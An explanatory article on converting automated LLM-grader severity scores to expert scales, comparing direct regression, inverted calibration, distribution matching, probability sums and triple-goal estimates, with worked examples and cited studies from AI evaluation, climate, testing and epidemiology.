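# Calibrating automated AI graders against expert labels: shrinkage of severe cases and inverse regression

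## Expert labels, cheap graders and two ways to calibrate

In AI evaluation, calibrating an automated grader means converting its scores into estimates of the scores that human experts would have given. The grader, also known as an autograder or LLM judge, is usually a large language model that scores another model's output against a written rubric. Evaluators use autograders because experts are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting one up. The best matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the reliability of autograders as mixed, with systematic biases that depend on the type of response, the scoring method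 and the subject.

Many evaluations therefore have the grader score everything and experts score a small sample. The evaluator then uses the expert scores to correct the grader's scores on the rest.

Suppose a developer wants to know how harmful 100,000 chatbot outputs are. A grader gives each one a severity score from 0 (harmless) to 10 (the worst the rubric describes), and the developer treats 7 or above as severe. Experts then grade 400 of the outputs on the same scale. The expert's number is the expert label, T, and the grader's number is the grader score, S. These 400 outputs are the calibration sample. For the other 99,600, the developer has only S and must estimate T. The expert label counts as the true value, except in discussions of the experts' own errors.

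*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used much the same arrangement to test ten language models on patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. With four scores for each model on each of 300 records, the study needed more than 10,000 gradings, too many for specialists, so a jury of three language models did the grading. Panels of specialists scored 330 diagnoses. The jury was about one point stricter than the panels on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers used the panels' scores to adjust the jury's scores to the panels' scale.

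Severe cases can be very rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort what users believe, value or do. The most common kind of severe case, a potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, the developer's 100,000 outputs would include 76 severe ones, and a random sample of 400 would contain an average of 0.3, so most such samples would have none. To show the experts severe cases, the developer may have to select outputs that are likely to be severe. This produces an enriched sample, in which severe cases are more common than in use. Bassett and colleagues also departed from random sampling, choosing 161 of their 300 records because the ward's diagnosis and the models' diagnoses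 disagreed most.

### Two lines through the same points

In a scatter plot of the 400 outputs, the horizontal axis shows the grader's score and the vertical axis shows the expert label. If the grader is any good, the points trend upward. The correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is 1 when they all lie on a rising line and 0 when there is no straight-line relation.

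A least-squares line is the straight line that minimises the sum of squared misses, measured either vertically or horizontally. Predicting T from S calls for minimising the vertical misses, which are errors in the estimated expert label. Predicting S from T calls for minimising the horizontal misses, which are errors in the grader score. The two methods give different lines unless every point lies exactly on one line.

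It helps to put the difference as a pair of questions about a grader score of 8:

- Among all the outputs that the grader scored 8, what is the average expert label?
- How severe does an output have to be for the grader to give it 8 on average?

Some outputs with a score of 8 are severe, and others are milder outputs that the grader happened to overrate. Their average label therefore depends on how common mild outputs are. But the average score for outputs of a given severity depends only on how the grader responds to them.

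Direct regression answers the question about the average label. It regresses expert labels on grader scores and uses the fitted value as the estimate:

estimated T = mean of T + r × (SD of T ÷ SD of S) × (S − mean of S)

SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Inverted calibration starts from the other line, the one that predicts grader scores from expert labels:

S = mean of S + r × (SD of S ÷ SD of T) × (T − mean of T)

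It then solves that equation for T:

estimated T = mean of T + (1 ÷ r) × (SD of T ÷ SD of S) × (S − mean of S)

The formulas for the estimate differ only in that direct regression multiplies by r and inverted calibration divides by it. They agree when r is 1. When r is near 0, dividing by it makes the inverted calibration estimates useless.

Eight made-up outputs are enough to show the effect. Their scores are spread more evenly over the scale than real harm scores would be, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

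| Output | Grader score S | Expert label T | Direct regression | Inverted calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| F | 4 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| G | 9 | 6 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| H | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

The expert labels average 4 and the grader scores average 5. They have the same spread, and their correlation is 2/3. For a grader score S, direct regression therefore estimates severity as 4 + 2/3 × (S − 5), and inverted calibration estimates it as 4 + 3/2 × (S − 5). For a new output with a grader score of 8 and no expert label, direct regression gives a severity of 6 and inverted calibration gives 8.5. With a cutoff of 7, the output counts as severe only under inverted calibration.

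Direct regression comes much closer to the expert's score for output G, and inverted calibration comes much closer for output H, so the table does not show which method gives better estimates. The estimate for output C is −0.5, which is not a possible score, because a straight line continues past the end of the scale.

The direct estimates run only from 2.0 to 6.7, while the expert labels run from 1 to 8. This is shrinkage, meaning that the estimates lie closer to the average than the true values do, by an amount that depends on r. A related effect, regression dilution, is the flattening of a fitted slope by random error in the predictor, which in direct regression is the grader score. Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that is not random error, so a reliability of 0.8 means that a fifth of the variance is random error.

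Grading the same output several times exposes some of this noise. In *Bloom*, which describes an open-source tool for testing AI models' behaviour, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had models score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied a good deal. But a grader that overrates the same mild output every time is also consistent, and its error still lowers its correlation with the experts.

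Evaluators also use conversions other than straight-line regression. Isotonic calibration, the method Bassett and colleagues chose, fits the best non-decreasing step function from grader scores to expert labels. A higher grader score never gives a lower estimate, but the function can otherwise take any shape. The method is more flexible than direct regression but still predicts T from S.

Distribution matching rescales the grader scores so that their spread or quantiles (cut points such as the median or the top 5%) equal those of the expert labels. It is not meant to predict individual labels. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends matching the mean and standard deviation on a set of 32 human-scored conversations, and *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches quantiles. In the eight-row example, matching the mean and standard deviation subtracts one point from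 every grader score, so the new output scored 8 gets a 7, which is between the two regression answers.

### What the literature calls them

Calibration is an old problem in measurement. Toutenburg and Shalabh (2001), in *Synthesizing the classical and inverse methods in linear calibration*, describe it as relating an accurate but costly instrument to a cheaper, quicker and less accurate one. Their example is a bathroom scale, whose maker marks the dial using known weights. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats an AI grader as a measuring instrument that also needs calibration.

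The comparison is limited because the maker of a scale chooses the weights, whereas nobody sets the severity of a chatbot's output in advance. Physical instruments also tend to be much more precise than graders. In *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, a paper from NASA and Virginia Tech on calibrating aircraft sensors, Parker, Vining and colleagues calculate that either method has practically zero bias for a sensor with 1% error. A grader whose correlation with experts is 2/3 has far more error than that.

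The statistical literature uses conflicting names for the two calibration methods. According to Rivers and Boone's *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014), Eisenhart regressed readings on true values in 1939 and solved the fitted line for the true value, a method that became known as "classical". In 1967 Krutchkoff proposed regressing true values on readings instead, and called that "inverse". His simulations favoured the new method and started a long dispute among statisticians. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) and *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (2015) use the same names, and the latter notes that "inverse" predictions shrink toward the mean compared with "classical" ones. Parker and colleagues, however, call Eisenhart's method "inverse" and Krutchkoff's "reverse".

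The confusion can reverse a paper's apparent conclusion. *Inverse calibration predicts better than classical calibration* (Centner, Massart and de Jong, 1998), a paper known to chemists, uses "inverse" to mean computing a substance's concentration from the measurement, which is direct regression. A reader used to NASA's vocabulary would take the title as an argument for the opposite method.

| Work | Name for direct regression | Name for inverted calibration |
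|---|---|---|
| Rivers and Boone | inverse | classical |
| Toutenburg and Shalabh | inverse | classical |
| Centner and colleagues | inverse | classical |
| Parker and colleagues | reverse | inverse |

Rivers and Boone point out that some authors also use "inverse regression" to mean the whole calibration problem. When someone proposes inverse regression to correct shrinkage in grader scores, they mean inverted calibration, as NASA does.

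Two other uses of the word "calibration" have little to do with the choice between the lines. Epidemiologists use regression calibration to study how a disease depends on something they could measure only with error, such as long-term blood pressure. They replace the measured value with an estimate of the true one, then fit the model of the disease. The grading example has no third variable like the disease. In machine learning, a classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 30% of the outputs to which it gives a 30% chance of being harmful are harmful. This sense doesn't apply to a severity estimate, such as 6 out of 10, because it is not a probability.

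### What the evaluator reports

Once the grader scores are on the experts' scale, the developer could report any of four quantities.

- The severity of one flagged output. The grader has given an output an 8, and someone has to decide whether to investigate.
- The average severity of all 100,000 outputs. Bassett and colleagues report average scores for each model.
- The difference between two models. Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In the hospital study the gap between the best and worst average scores was 29% before calibration and 13% after it, a narrowing that Bassett and colleagues put down to the ceiling of 5 on their scale.
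- The share above threshold, meaning the fraction of outputs whose severity exceeds a fixed cutoff. Gupta and colleagues' main measure is the share of test conversations scoring 7 or more out of 10, and the 0.076% in Sharma and colleagues' study is a figure of the same type.

There is no reason to assume that one conversion works for all of these uses. A decision about a flagged output depends on the error in that output's estimate. An average can be accurate even when the individual estimates are badly off, provided the errors cancel. The share of outputs above a threshold depends on how many estimates exceed it, and so on how widely the estimates spread. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model graders on occupational tasks, concludes that the calibration has to match the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate.

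This happens even with the eight made-up outputs. The expert labels, the direct estimates and the inverted estimates all average exactly 4, but the number of outputs at 7 or above is one in the expert labels, none in the direct estimates and two in the inverted estimates.

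## How far each method moves an extreme case

How wrong these counts get depends mainly on how well the grader agrees with the experts. If expert labels and grader scores both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the points in their scatter plot form an ellipse that is densest in the middle, the correlation r between them is enough to calculate the error exactly. Subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts both on a standard scale, where a label of 3 is 3 standard deviations more severe than average. If the developer's labels averaged 1 and had a standard deviation of 2, the cutoff of 7 would be 3 on this scale.

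Real severity scores often have longer tails than a bell curve, and experts make errors too, but the simple case shows what causes the problem.

### Shrinkage and overshoot

On the standard scale, the line that predicts grader scores from expert labels becomes

S = r × T + error

The error is the part of the score that severity doesn't explain. Its mean is zero, and its variance is 1 − r² because S has a variance of 1 and r × T accounts for r² of that.

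Direct regression estimates severity as r × S. Substituting the line above for S gives

direct estimate = r² × T + r × error

Among outputs with the same true severity t, the errors average out and direct regression gives a mean estimate of r² × t. The grader's score averages only r × t, and the regression multiplies that score by r again. If the correlation r is 0.7, an output 3 standard deviations above average in severity gets a grader score of 2.1 on average, which direct regression reduces to 1.47, less than half the true value.

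Inverted calibration divides the score by r instead:

inverted estimate = T + error ÷ r

After inversion, the mean estimate for outputs of true severity t is t, so the estimates are no longer shrunk toward the average. But dividing by r also enlarges the error, so the estimates spread further from the average than the true values do. The estimates have a standard deviation of 1/r, or 1.43 when r is 0.7, compared with 1 for the true values.

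On this scale, scores and labels already have the same mean and spread, so distribution matching returns S unchanged as its estimate.

| | Direct regression | Distribution matching | Inverted calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | r × S | S | S ÷ r |
| Mean estimate when the true severity is t | r² × t | r × t | t |
| Mean true severity when the estimate is c | c | r × c | r² × c |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | r | 1 | 1/r |
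| Mean squared error | 1 − r² | 2 × (1 − r) | (1 − r²) ÷ r² |

The last row gives the mean squared error over all outputs. A developer who ignored the grader and gave every output the average severity would have an error of 1. At r = 0.7, direct regression reduces this to 0.51 and distribution matching to 0.60. Inverted calibration has an error of 1.04, so for individual outputs it is slightly less accurate than ignoring the grader. Its error is above 1 whenever the correlation is below about 0.71.

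These figures mostly reflect ordinary outputs, because most outputs are ordinary. Inverted calibration has the smaller mean squared error for outputs whose true severity is more than √(1 + 1/r²) standard deviations from the average. At r = 0.7 that threshold is 1.74 standard deviations, so direct regression is better for 92% of outputs. For an output whose true severity is 3 standard deviations above the average, at the same r, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.6 standard deviations under direct regression and 1.0 under inverted calibration.

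Climate researchers have to make the same choice. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* used rings from 247 Scots pines in northern Sweden to estimate summer temperatures from 1496 to 1912, before local measurements began. Inverted calibration put some of those summers below 0 °C, which the paper calls implausible. Direct regression gave believable temperatures, but the paper warns that this may be only because the method pulls estimates toward twentieth-century temperatures. It concludes that inverted calibration is preferable for inferring unusual temperatures. A developer who knew that an output was unusually severe would have the same reason to prefer inverted calibration, but in practice the developer has only the grader's score to judge severity by.

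### Two kinds of unbiasedness

Both methods can fairly be called unbiased, but in different senses. Inverted estimates are right on average among outputs with the same true severity, and direct estimates among outputs with the same grader score.

With r = 0.7, an inverted estimate of 3 corresponds to a grader score of 2.1. Outputs with that score have an average true severity of 0.7 × 2.1 = 1.47. This is consistent with outputs of true severity 3 getting an average inverted estimate of 3, because those outputs are a small minority of the ones that the grader scores at 2.1.

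Under the bell curve, outputs at 1.47 are about 31 times as common as outputs at 3. An output at 1.47 usually scores about 1.03, so the grader has to overrate it by 1.5 times the error's standard deviation to reach 2.1. A score of 2.1 is therefore about a third as likely for an output at 1.47 as for one at 3. Multiplying 31 by a third gives about ten outputs at 1.47 for every one at 3 among those scored 2.1.

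The tree-ring paper shows that the two methods differ only in whether they account for how common each value is. If we take the model behind inverted calibration, also assume that the unknown temperatures are independent draws from one normal distribution, and apply Bayes' rule, we get direct regression.

An evaluator sees scores but not true severities, so the second kind of unbiasedness matters when estimating how severe a flagged output is. If the grader gives an output 2.1, the best estimate of its severity is 1.47. Reporting 3 would be about twice that estimate.

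The first kind is useful for comparing groups. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) studied maps of household wealth that a machine-learning model made from satellite images. Such maps make poor places look richer and rich places look poorer. When researchers use a map to measure the effect of aid, the wealth estimates for aided and unaided places both move toward the same average, so the measured effect is too small. Pettersson and colleagues prove that if a prediction equals k times the true value, plus a constant and random error, the estimated effect is k times the true effect. They also show that inverted calibration restores the full effect when the line is fitted to places the model had not trained on.

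For graders, k is r² if the evaluator starts from direct estimates. Suppose one chatbot's outputs are on average 1 standard deviation more severe than another's. With r = 0.7 and one calibration line for both chatbots, direct regression shows a gap of 0.49 standard deviations, and inverted calibration shows a gap of 1. The proof requires the grader's error to be unrelated to which chatbot produced the output, so a grader that is lenient toward one chatbot would bias the comparison under either method.

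Another remedy is to fit each group separately, so that estimates shrink toward their own group's average. Pettersson and colleagues' second method, Tweedie's correction, estimates true wealth from the prediction separately for aided and unaided places. In an example from school testing, von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy's *What are plausible values and why are they useful?* reports a simulation of 4,000 students from richer and poorer families, with a true gap of 1.40 between the two groups' average abilities. On an eight-question test, the estimated gap was 1.11 when estimates shrank toward the overall average and 1.37 when they shrank toward each group's own average.

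### Counting outputs above a cutoff

Suppose the developer has 10,000 outputs, calls an output severe if its true severity is above 3, and uses a grader whose correlation with the experts is 0.7. Under the normal distribution, 0.135% of the outputs are severe, or about 13.5.

A direct estimate goes above 3 only if the grader score is above 3 ÷ 0.7 = 4.29. The expected number of such outputs is 0.09. The developer would have to grade about 110,000 outputs to expect one, and about 148 of those outputs would be severe cases.

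An inverted estimate is above 3 when the score is above 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. About 179 outputs score that high, 13 times the number that are truly severe. Only about 8 of the 179 are truly severe, and the grader scored another 5 severe outputs too low to be included. The 179 have an average inverted estimate of 3.5 but an average true severity of 1.7.

The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger grader. The last column gives the average true severity of outputs whose inverted estimate is exactly 3.

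| Correlation r | Truly above 3 | Direct estimate above 3 | Inverted estimate above 3 | True severity at an inverted estimate of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.00001 | 668 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 13.5 | 0.09 | 179 | 1.47 |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 35 | 2.43 |

Even at r = 0.9, direct regression gives under a third of the true count, and inverted calibration gives more than double it. Both errors are proportionally larger for rarer categories, so a less extreme cutoff reduces them. With a cutoff of 2 and r = 0.7, about 228 outputs are truly above the cutoff, while direct regression gives 21 and inverted calibration gives 808.

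The same formulas appear in work on disease and pollution maps. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) uses a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,677 American homes, with between one and 261 homes per county. A county's observed average equals its true average plus noise, so it behaves like an inverted estimate. The usual statistical correction, which pulls each county's average toward the overall mean, behaves like a direct estimate. For counties with two surveyed homes, the paper's figures imply a correlation of 0.70 between observed and true averages, the same as for the grader above.

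Gelman and Price marked the top 10% of counties in a model where radon was unrelated to the number of homes surveyed. Counties with fewer than about six surveyed homes were far too likely to be marked when the ranking used observed averages, and far too unlikely when it used corrected ones. A grader that was less reliable in some languages could produce the same pattern. Suppose outputs in all the languages were equally harmful and the developer calibrated each language separately. In the languages where the grader was less reliable, inverted calibration would flag too many outputs and direct regression would flag too few.

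### What distribution matching gets right

Distribution matching gives the correct count in this example. Its estimates are the standardised grader scores, which follow the same bell curve as the expert labels, so about 13.5 of them are above 3 for any value of r.

At r = 0.7, only about 2.3 of the 13.5 outputs flagged by matching are truly above the cutoff. The other 11.2 are milder outputs that the grader overrated, and they offset an equal number of severe outputs that it underrated. Outputs with a matched estimate of exactly 3 have an average true severity of 2.1 (1.5 at r = 0.5 and 2.7 at r = 0.9), so matching still overstates the severity of individual flagged outputs, though by less than inverted calibration does.

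Matching also requires knowing how the expert labels are distributed far out in the tail, where a random calibration sample of 400 outputs will probably have none. In this example, the bell curve specifies the shape of the tail. With real data, the developer would have to assume a shape or collect many more labels.

All three methods put the outputs in the same order, because each one only multiplies the grader score by a positive number. A severity cutoff of 3 therefore corresponds to a grader score of 4.29 for direct regression, 3 for distribution matching and 2.1 for inverted calibration. The conversion hardly matters for choosing which outputs experts read, because the developer can start from the highest grader score and work down until the experts run out of time.

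### Adding up probabilities

Inversion isn't necessary to get the count right. Among outputs with grader score S, the true severities follow a bell curve with mean r × S and standard deviation √(1 − r²), which is 0.71 when r is 0.7. Direct regression reports only the mean of that curve. The rest of the curve gives the probability that the output is above the cutoff:

probability of exceeding 3 = area of the curve above 3

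An output that scores 3 has a 10% chance of being truly above the cutoff. At a score of 2.1 the chance is 1.6%, and at a score of 1 it is 0.06%. The developer adds up these probabilities for all 10,000 outputs to estimate how many are severe.

| Grader score | Outputs | Average probability of exceeding 3 | Expected severe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8,413 | 0.006% | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1,359 | 0.3% | 4.1 |
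| 2 to 3 | 214 | 3.1% | 6.6 |
| Above 3 | 13.5 | 17% | 2.3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 0.135% | 13.5 |

The sum is 13.5 by the law of total probability. The overall share of outputs that are severe equals the share that are severe at each grader score, averaged over all grader scores. Gelman and Price use the same step to show that averaging each county's probability of exceeding a cutoff gives the true share of counties above it, however many homes the surveyors visited.

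The table also shows why the direct count is nearly zero. A direct estimate is above 3 only when the output is more likely than not to be severe. Hardly any outputs reach that point, so the direct count treats nearly all the probabilities as zero. But the 1,573 outputs with scores between 1 and 3 contain nearly 11 severe ones, even though each output is probably harmless.

Testing agencies do much the same thing when they report what share of pupils reach a given standard. For each pupil, they draw random values, called plausible values, from the distribution of abilities that fits the pupil's answers. Von Davier and colleagues illustrate this with 20 simulated basketball players who each take ten free throws. The standard deviation of the players' true long-run success rates was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for their observed rates and 5.0 for the shrunken estimates. Two sets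 of plausible values had standard deviations of 10.1 and 10.0, close to the true figure. For the simulated students who took the eight-question test, the standard deviation was 0.99 for true ability, 0.87 for shrunken estimates, 1.02 for an unshrunken type of estimate and 0.97 for plausible values.

A developer calibrating grader scores could restore their spread by adding random noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) to each direct estimate. The share of values above 3 and the percentiles would then be right on average. The noisy values would be unsuitable for judging individual outputs, and von Davier and colleagues give the same warning about pupils. They also warn against averaging several plausible values for each pupil before calculating the results. In their simulation, this brought the standard deviation back down to 0.88, because averaging removes the added noise.

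The weakness of adding probabilities is that the result depends on the assumed distribution of expert labels. If the grader is useless (r is 0), every output has the same 0.135% probability and the sum is still 13.5. That count comes entirely from the assumed bell curve, so if the curve is wrong, the count is too. *What can we learn from plausible values* makes the general point that draws reproduce the population's distribution if they come from the correct curves, but that in practice analysts have to assume a starting distribution. A better grader reduces the dependence on that assumption because its scores carry more of the information. The developer also needs to check against expert labels that the probabilities are calibrated.

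### Why one list of estimates is not enough

Statisticians have known since the 1980s that a list with one estimated severity per output can't serve every purpose perfectly. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) traces this result to a 1984 paper by Louis, which covered the normal distribution, and a 1992 paper by Ghosh, which extended it to other distributions. Both papers concern posterior means. A posterior mean is the average of a quantity's possible values, weighted by their probability given the data. In the grading example, the posterior mean is the direct estimate.

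The theorem is that posterior means vary less than we should expect the true values to vary, unless the data leave no uncertainty about how the values differ. In the example, the true severities have a variance of 1 and the direct estimates a variance of r². The difference, 1 − r², is the uncertainty that remains about each output's true severity once its score is known.

Louis's remedy was the constrained Bayes estimate. It minimises the squared error under the condition that the whole set of estimates has the right mean and variance. The solution takes each posterior mean's distance from the average and multiplies it by

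√(1 + average remaining variance ÷ variance of the posterior means)

When the remaining variance is 1 − r² and the posterior means have variance r², the constrained Bayes multiplier is 1/r. Multiplying the direct estimate, r × S, by 1/r gives S, so constrained Bayes and distribution matching are the same here. Distribution matching therefore has the smallest squared error of any set of estimates with the right mean and spread, which is a better reason to use it than convenience. Correcting the spread raises the mean squared error by (1 − r)² compared with the direct estimate, from 0.51 to 0.60 at r = 0.7.

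Constrained Bayes corrects only the mean and variance. The 2011 thesis points out that it can represent the distribution poorly when the true values are heavily skewed, as severity scores often are. *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models* (Shen and Louis, 1998) seeks one set of estimates that works for individual values, ranks and the histogram (the distribution of the whole set). Shen and Louis state that no one set can be best for all three, so their three-step method aims for a good compromise.

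1. Estimate the whole distribution. For each possible cutoff, average the outputs' probabilities of being below it. This is the sum-of-probabilities method, repeated at every cutoff.
2. Estimate each output's rank, by averaging the ranks it could have given the uncertainty about all the outputs.
3. Give the highest-ranked output the top value in the estimated distribution, the next output the next value, and so on down.

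With 10,000 outputs and a bell curve, the output with the highest grader score would get an estimate of 3.89, whatever its exact score. Distribution matching gives nearly the same results here, because the estimated distribution is the bell curve and the ranks follow the grader scores. The methods differ more when the distribution is skewed. Shen and Louis compared posterior means, constrained Bayes and their triple-goal estimates mathematically and in simulations, and found that triple-goal estimates did best across the three purposes.

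The compromise still overstates outputs at the top of the list. It also depends on the assumed distribution of true values, as does the sum of probabilities. *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009), a paper on a related problem, calls the triple-goal method "not robust" because of this dependence.

Ranking outputs becomes a separate problem when the grader is more reliable for some outputs than for others. Lin, Louis and colleagues write in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (2006) that most ranking methods agree if whichever of two units is more likely to exceed one cutoff is also more likely to exceed every other. A single grader meets this condition if its correlation with expert labels is the same for all outputs. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 for English outputs and 0.6 for Swahili ones, and that labels have the same distribution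 in both languages. An English output with a direct estimate of 2.0 has a 1.1% chance of being above 3. A Swahili output with a direct estimate of only 1.6 has a 4.0% chance, because its true severity is much less certain. Someone looking for outputs above 3 should therefore read the Swahili one first, although its estimated severity is lower.

Lin and colleagues prove that ranking units by their probability of belonging to the top group minimises the number of misclassified units. Their examples include kidney dialysis providers. They caution that even the best possible ranking can perform poorly when the data are noisy.

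There is still a case for publishing a single compromise set of estimates. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) argue in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* that one set that performs well for all three purposes makes results easier to communicate and more credible. A report that rates the same output at 1.5 on one page and 2.1 on another might well puzzle readers.

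An evaluator can keep the alternatives available with little extra work. Lockwood's *triple_goal*, a function for the statistical language R, returns posterior means, constrained Bayes estimates, triple-goal estimates and ranks together. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) includes code that builds triple-goal estimates from only a posterior mean and a standard deviation for each site in a trial. The code draws 5,000 values per site from a normal distribution, pools them to estimate the distribution across sites, and places each site in it by expected rank. A developer with grader scores has both quantities for every output, a posterior mean of r × S and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The sum of probabilities also requires only these two.

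## Noisy experts, long-tailed severity and scale limits

In real grading, experts make errors, scores have an upper limit, and severity often has a longer tail than a bell curve. The bell-curve formulas leave out all three, and each one changes how direct regression compares with inverted calibration.

### Errors in the expert labels

Two experts will often grade the same output differently. Testing agencies have the same problem with essays, and they deal with it by defining a true score, the average that an essay would get from an unlimited number of markers. If t is an output's true severity in this sense, one expert's label is

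T = t + expert error

where the error averages zero and does not depend on t.

Direct regression still works well when expert labels are noisy. At every grader score, some labels are too high and others too low, so the average label and the slope stay the same. The developer only needs more labels to estimate the slope equally well, about 50% more if the grader's correlation with true severity is 0.7 and the labels' reliability is 0.8.

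In inverted calibration the labels are the predictor, so their errors cause regression dilution. Fontanari and Santos (2026), in *The Same Problem by Different Names*, show that the fitted slope equals the true slope times the predictor's reliability, while error in the outcome makes no difference. Inverted calibration then divides by a slope that is too small. Its estimates, measured from the average, overshoot by one over the labels' reliability:

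mean inverted estimate = t ÷ reliability

At a reliability of 0.8 this is 1.25t, so an output 3 standard deviations above average gets a mean estimate of 3.75. The effect on counts is larger. With r = 0.7, inverted calibration puts 465 in 10,000 outputs above 3, up from 179, though only 13.5 are truly above 3.

Expert error also biases the two methods that got this count right, distribution matching and adding up probabilities. The error makes the labels spread more widely than the true severities, so if experts graded all 10,000 outputs, about 36 would get a label above 3. Both methods reproduce the distribution of labels, errors included, so they also give about 36 unless the developer first removes the extra spread from expert error.

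The correlation between two experts' independent grades of the same outputs estimates the reliability of a single expert's label. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) cites a set of student essays in which this correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the essay question. Those values would make inverted estimates too large by factors of 1.6 and 1.2, respectively. Experts grading harm may agree more or less than essay markers do.

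Noisy labels also make a grader look worse than it is. In a simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the same automated scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of two markers who agreed well and at 0.69 with the average of two who agreed poorly.

To correct the overshoot, the developer can have a second expert grade a random part of the sample. The developer then estimates the experts' reliability from the two sets of grades and multiplies each inverted estimate's distance from the average by that reliability. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-graded responses, or perhaps 500 if the markers' correlation is above 0.65, but the developer has only 400 labels in total. With 100 double-graded responses and poor agreement, some of their simulated estimates implied that the grader explained 160% of the variance in true scores, which is impossible. Double grading also measures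 only random disagreement, so it misses errors that all the experts share, such as misreading the rubric in the same way.

Direct regression is safe only if the labels scatter around the true severities. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* calls this classical error and contrasts it with Berkson error, in which the true values scatter around the measured one. Labels could have Berkson error if an expert graded a whole conversation and the developer copied the grade to every message in it. The effect would be similar if an unsure expert gave a best guess near the middle of the scale.

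*Measurement error in time-series analysis* notes that pure Berkson error in a predictor does not bias the slope, so with this kind of label error, inverted calibration no longer overshoots. Direct regression now shrinks its estimates too much, because it predicts the labels, which vary less than the true severities. If the labels have 80% of the variance of the true severities, an output that should get a direct estimate of 2 gets 1.6.

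### Deming regression

Deming regression fits one line while allowing for random error in both variables. The user has to supply λ, the variance of the grader's error divided by the variance of the experts' error. The slope of the line that relates grader scores to true severity is then

slope = [V − λW + √((V − λW)² + 4λC²)] ÷ 2C

where V is the variance of the grader scores, W is the variance of the labels and C is their covariance (their correlation times both standard deviations). Dividing a score's distance from the average by this slope gives the severity estimate.

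In the example with r = 0.7 and a label reliability of 0.8, V is 1, W is 1.25 and C is 0.7. The grader's error has a variance of 0.51 and the experts' error 0.25, so the correct λ is 2.04. The formula then gives a slope of 0.70, which is right. Other values of λ give other answers from the same data:

| Assumed λ | Slope | Mean estimate when true severity is 3 | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|---|
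| 0 | 1.43 | 1.47 | Direct regression |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 2.35 | Distribution matching |
| 1 | 0.84 | 2.51 | Orthogonal regression |
| 2.04 (correct) | 0.70 | 3.00 | |
| Infinite | 0.56 | 3.75 | Inverted calibration |

Orthogonal regression minimises the perpendicular distances from the points to the line. The table lists direct regression as the method for a grader that makes no errors because Deming regression is used to estimate how the grader responds to true severity, whereas direct regression is used to predict severity from a noisy score.

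The difficulty is finding λ. Fontanari and Santos point out that in their bell-curve model, λ cannot be estimated from the two sets of measurements alone, and that a wrong value can bias the slope in either direction. *Robust estimation of carbon dioxide airborne fraction under measurement errors* (2024), a paper on how much emitted carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, makes the same objection to Deming regression.

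Grading each output several times isn't enough to set λ, because a consistent grader can still be wrong. If a developer took the Claude models' steady scores in Gupta and colleagues' test as a sign of tiny grader error, they would set λ close to zero, and Deming regression would return nearly the direct line.

Dividing the flattened slope by the labels' reliability is simpler. In the example, 0.56 ÷ 0.8 gives the correct slope of 0.70. The developer needs to know only the experts' error, which Fontanari and Santos see as the method's practical advantage. But the correct slope only lowers the inverted count from 465 to 179, which is still far too many.

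A flattened slope does not always need correcting, as Berglund (2012) points out in *Regression dilution bias*. The direct slope is flat because the grader is noisy, but the scores the developer wants to convert are just as noisy as those in the calibration sample, so the flat slope is the right one for predicting severity from them. Dividing it by the grader's reliability, here r², would change the slope from r to 1/r and produce inverted calibration.

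### Long-tailed severity

Tweedie's formula does not require severity to follow a bell curve. It gives the average true severity at a grader score S for any distribution of severity:

average t = S + σ² × (slope of log f at S)

The formula assumes that the score equals the true severity plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The function f describes how common each score is. At the high end, scores become rarer as they rise, so the slope of log f is negative and the formula reduces the score. The reduction is larger when scores become rarer more quickly, because a high score is then more likely to belong to a milder output that the grader overrated.

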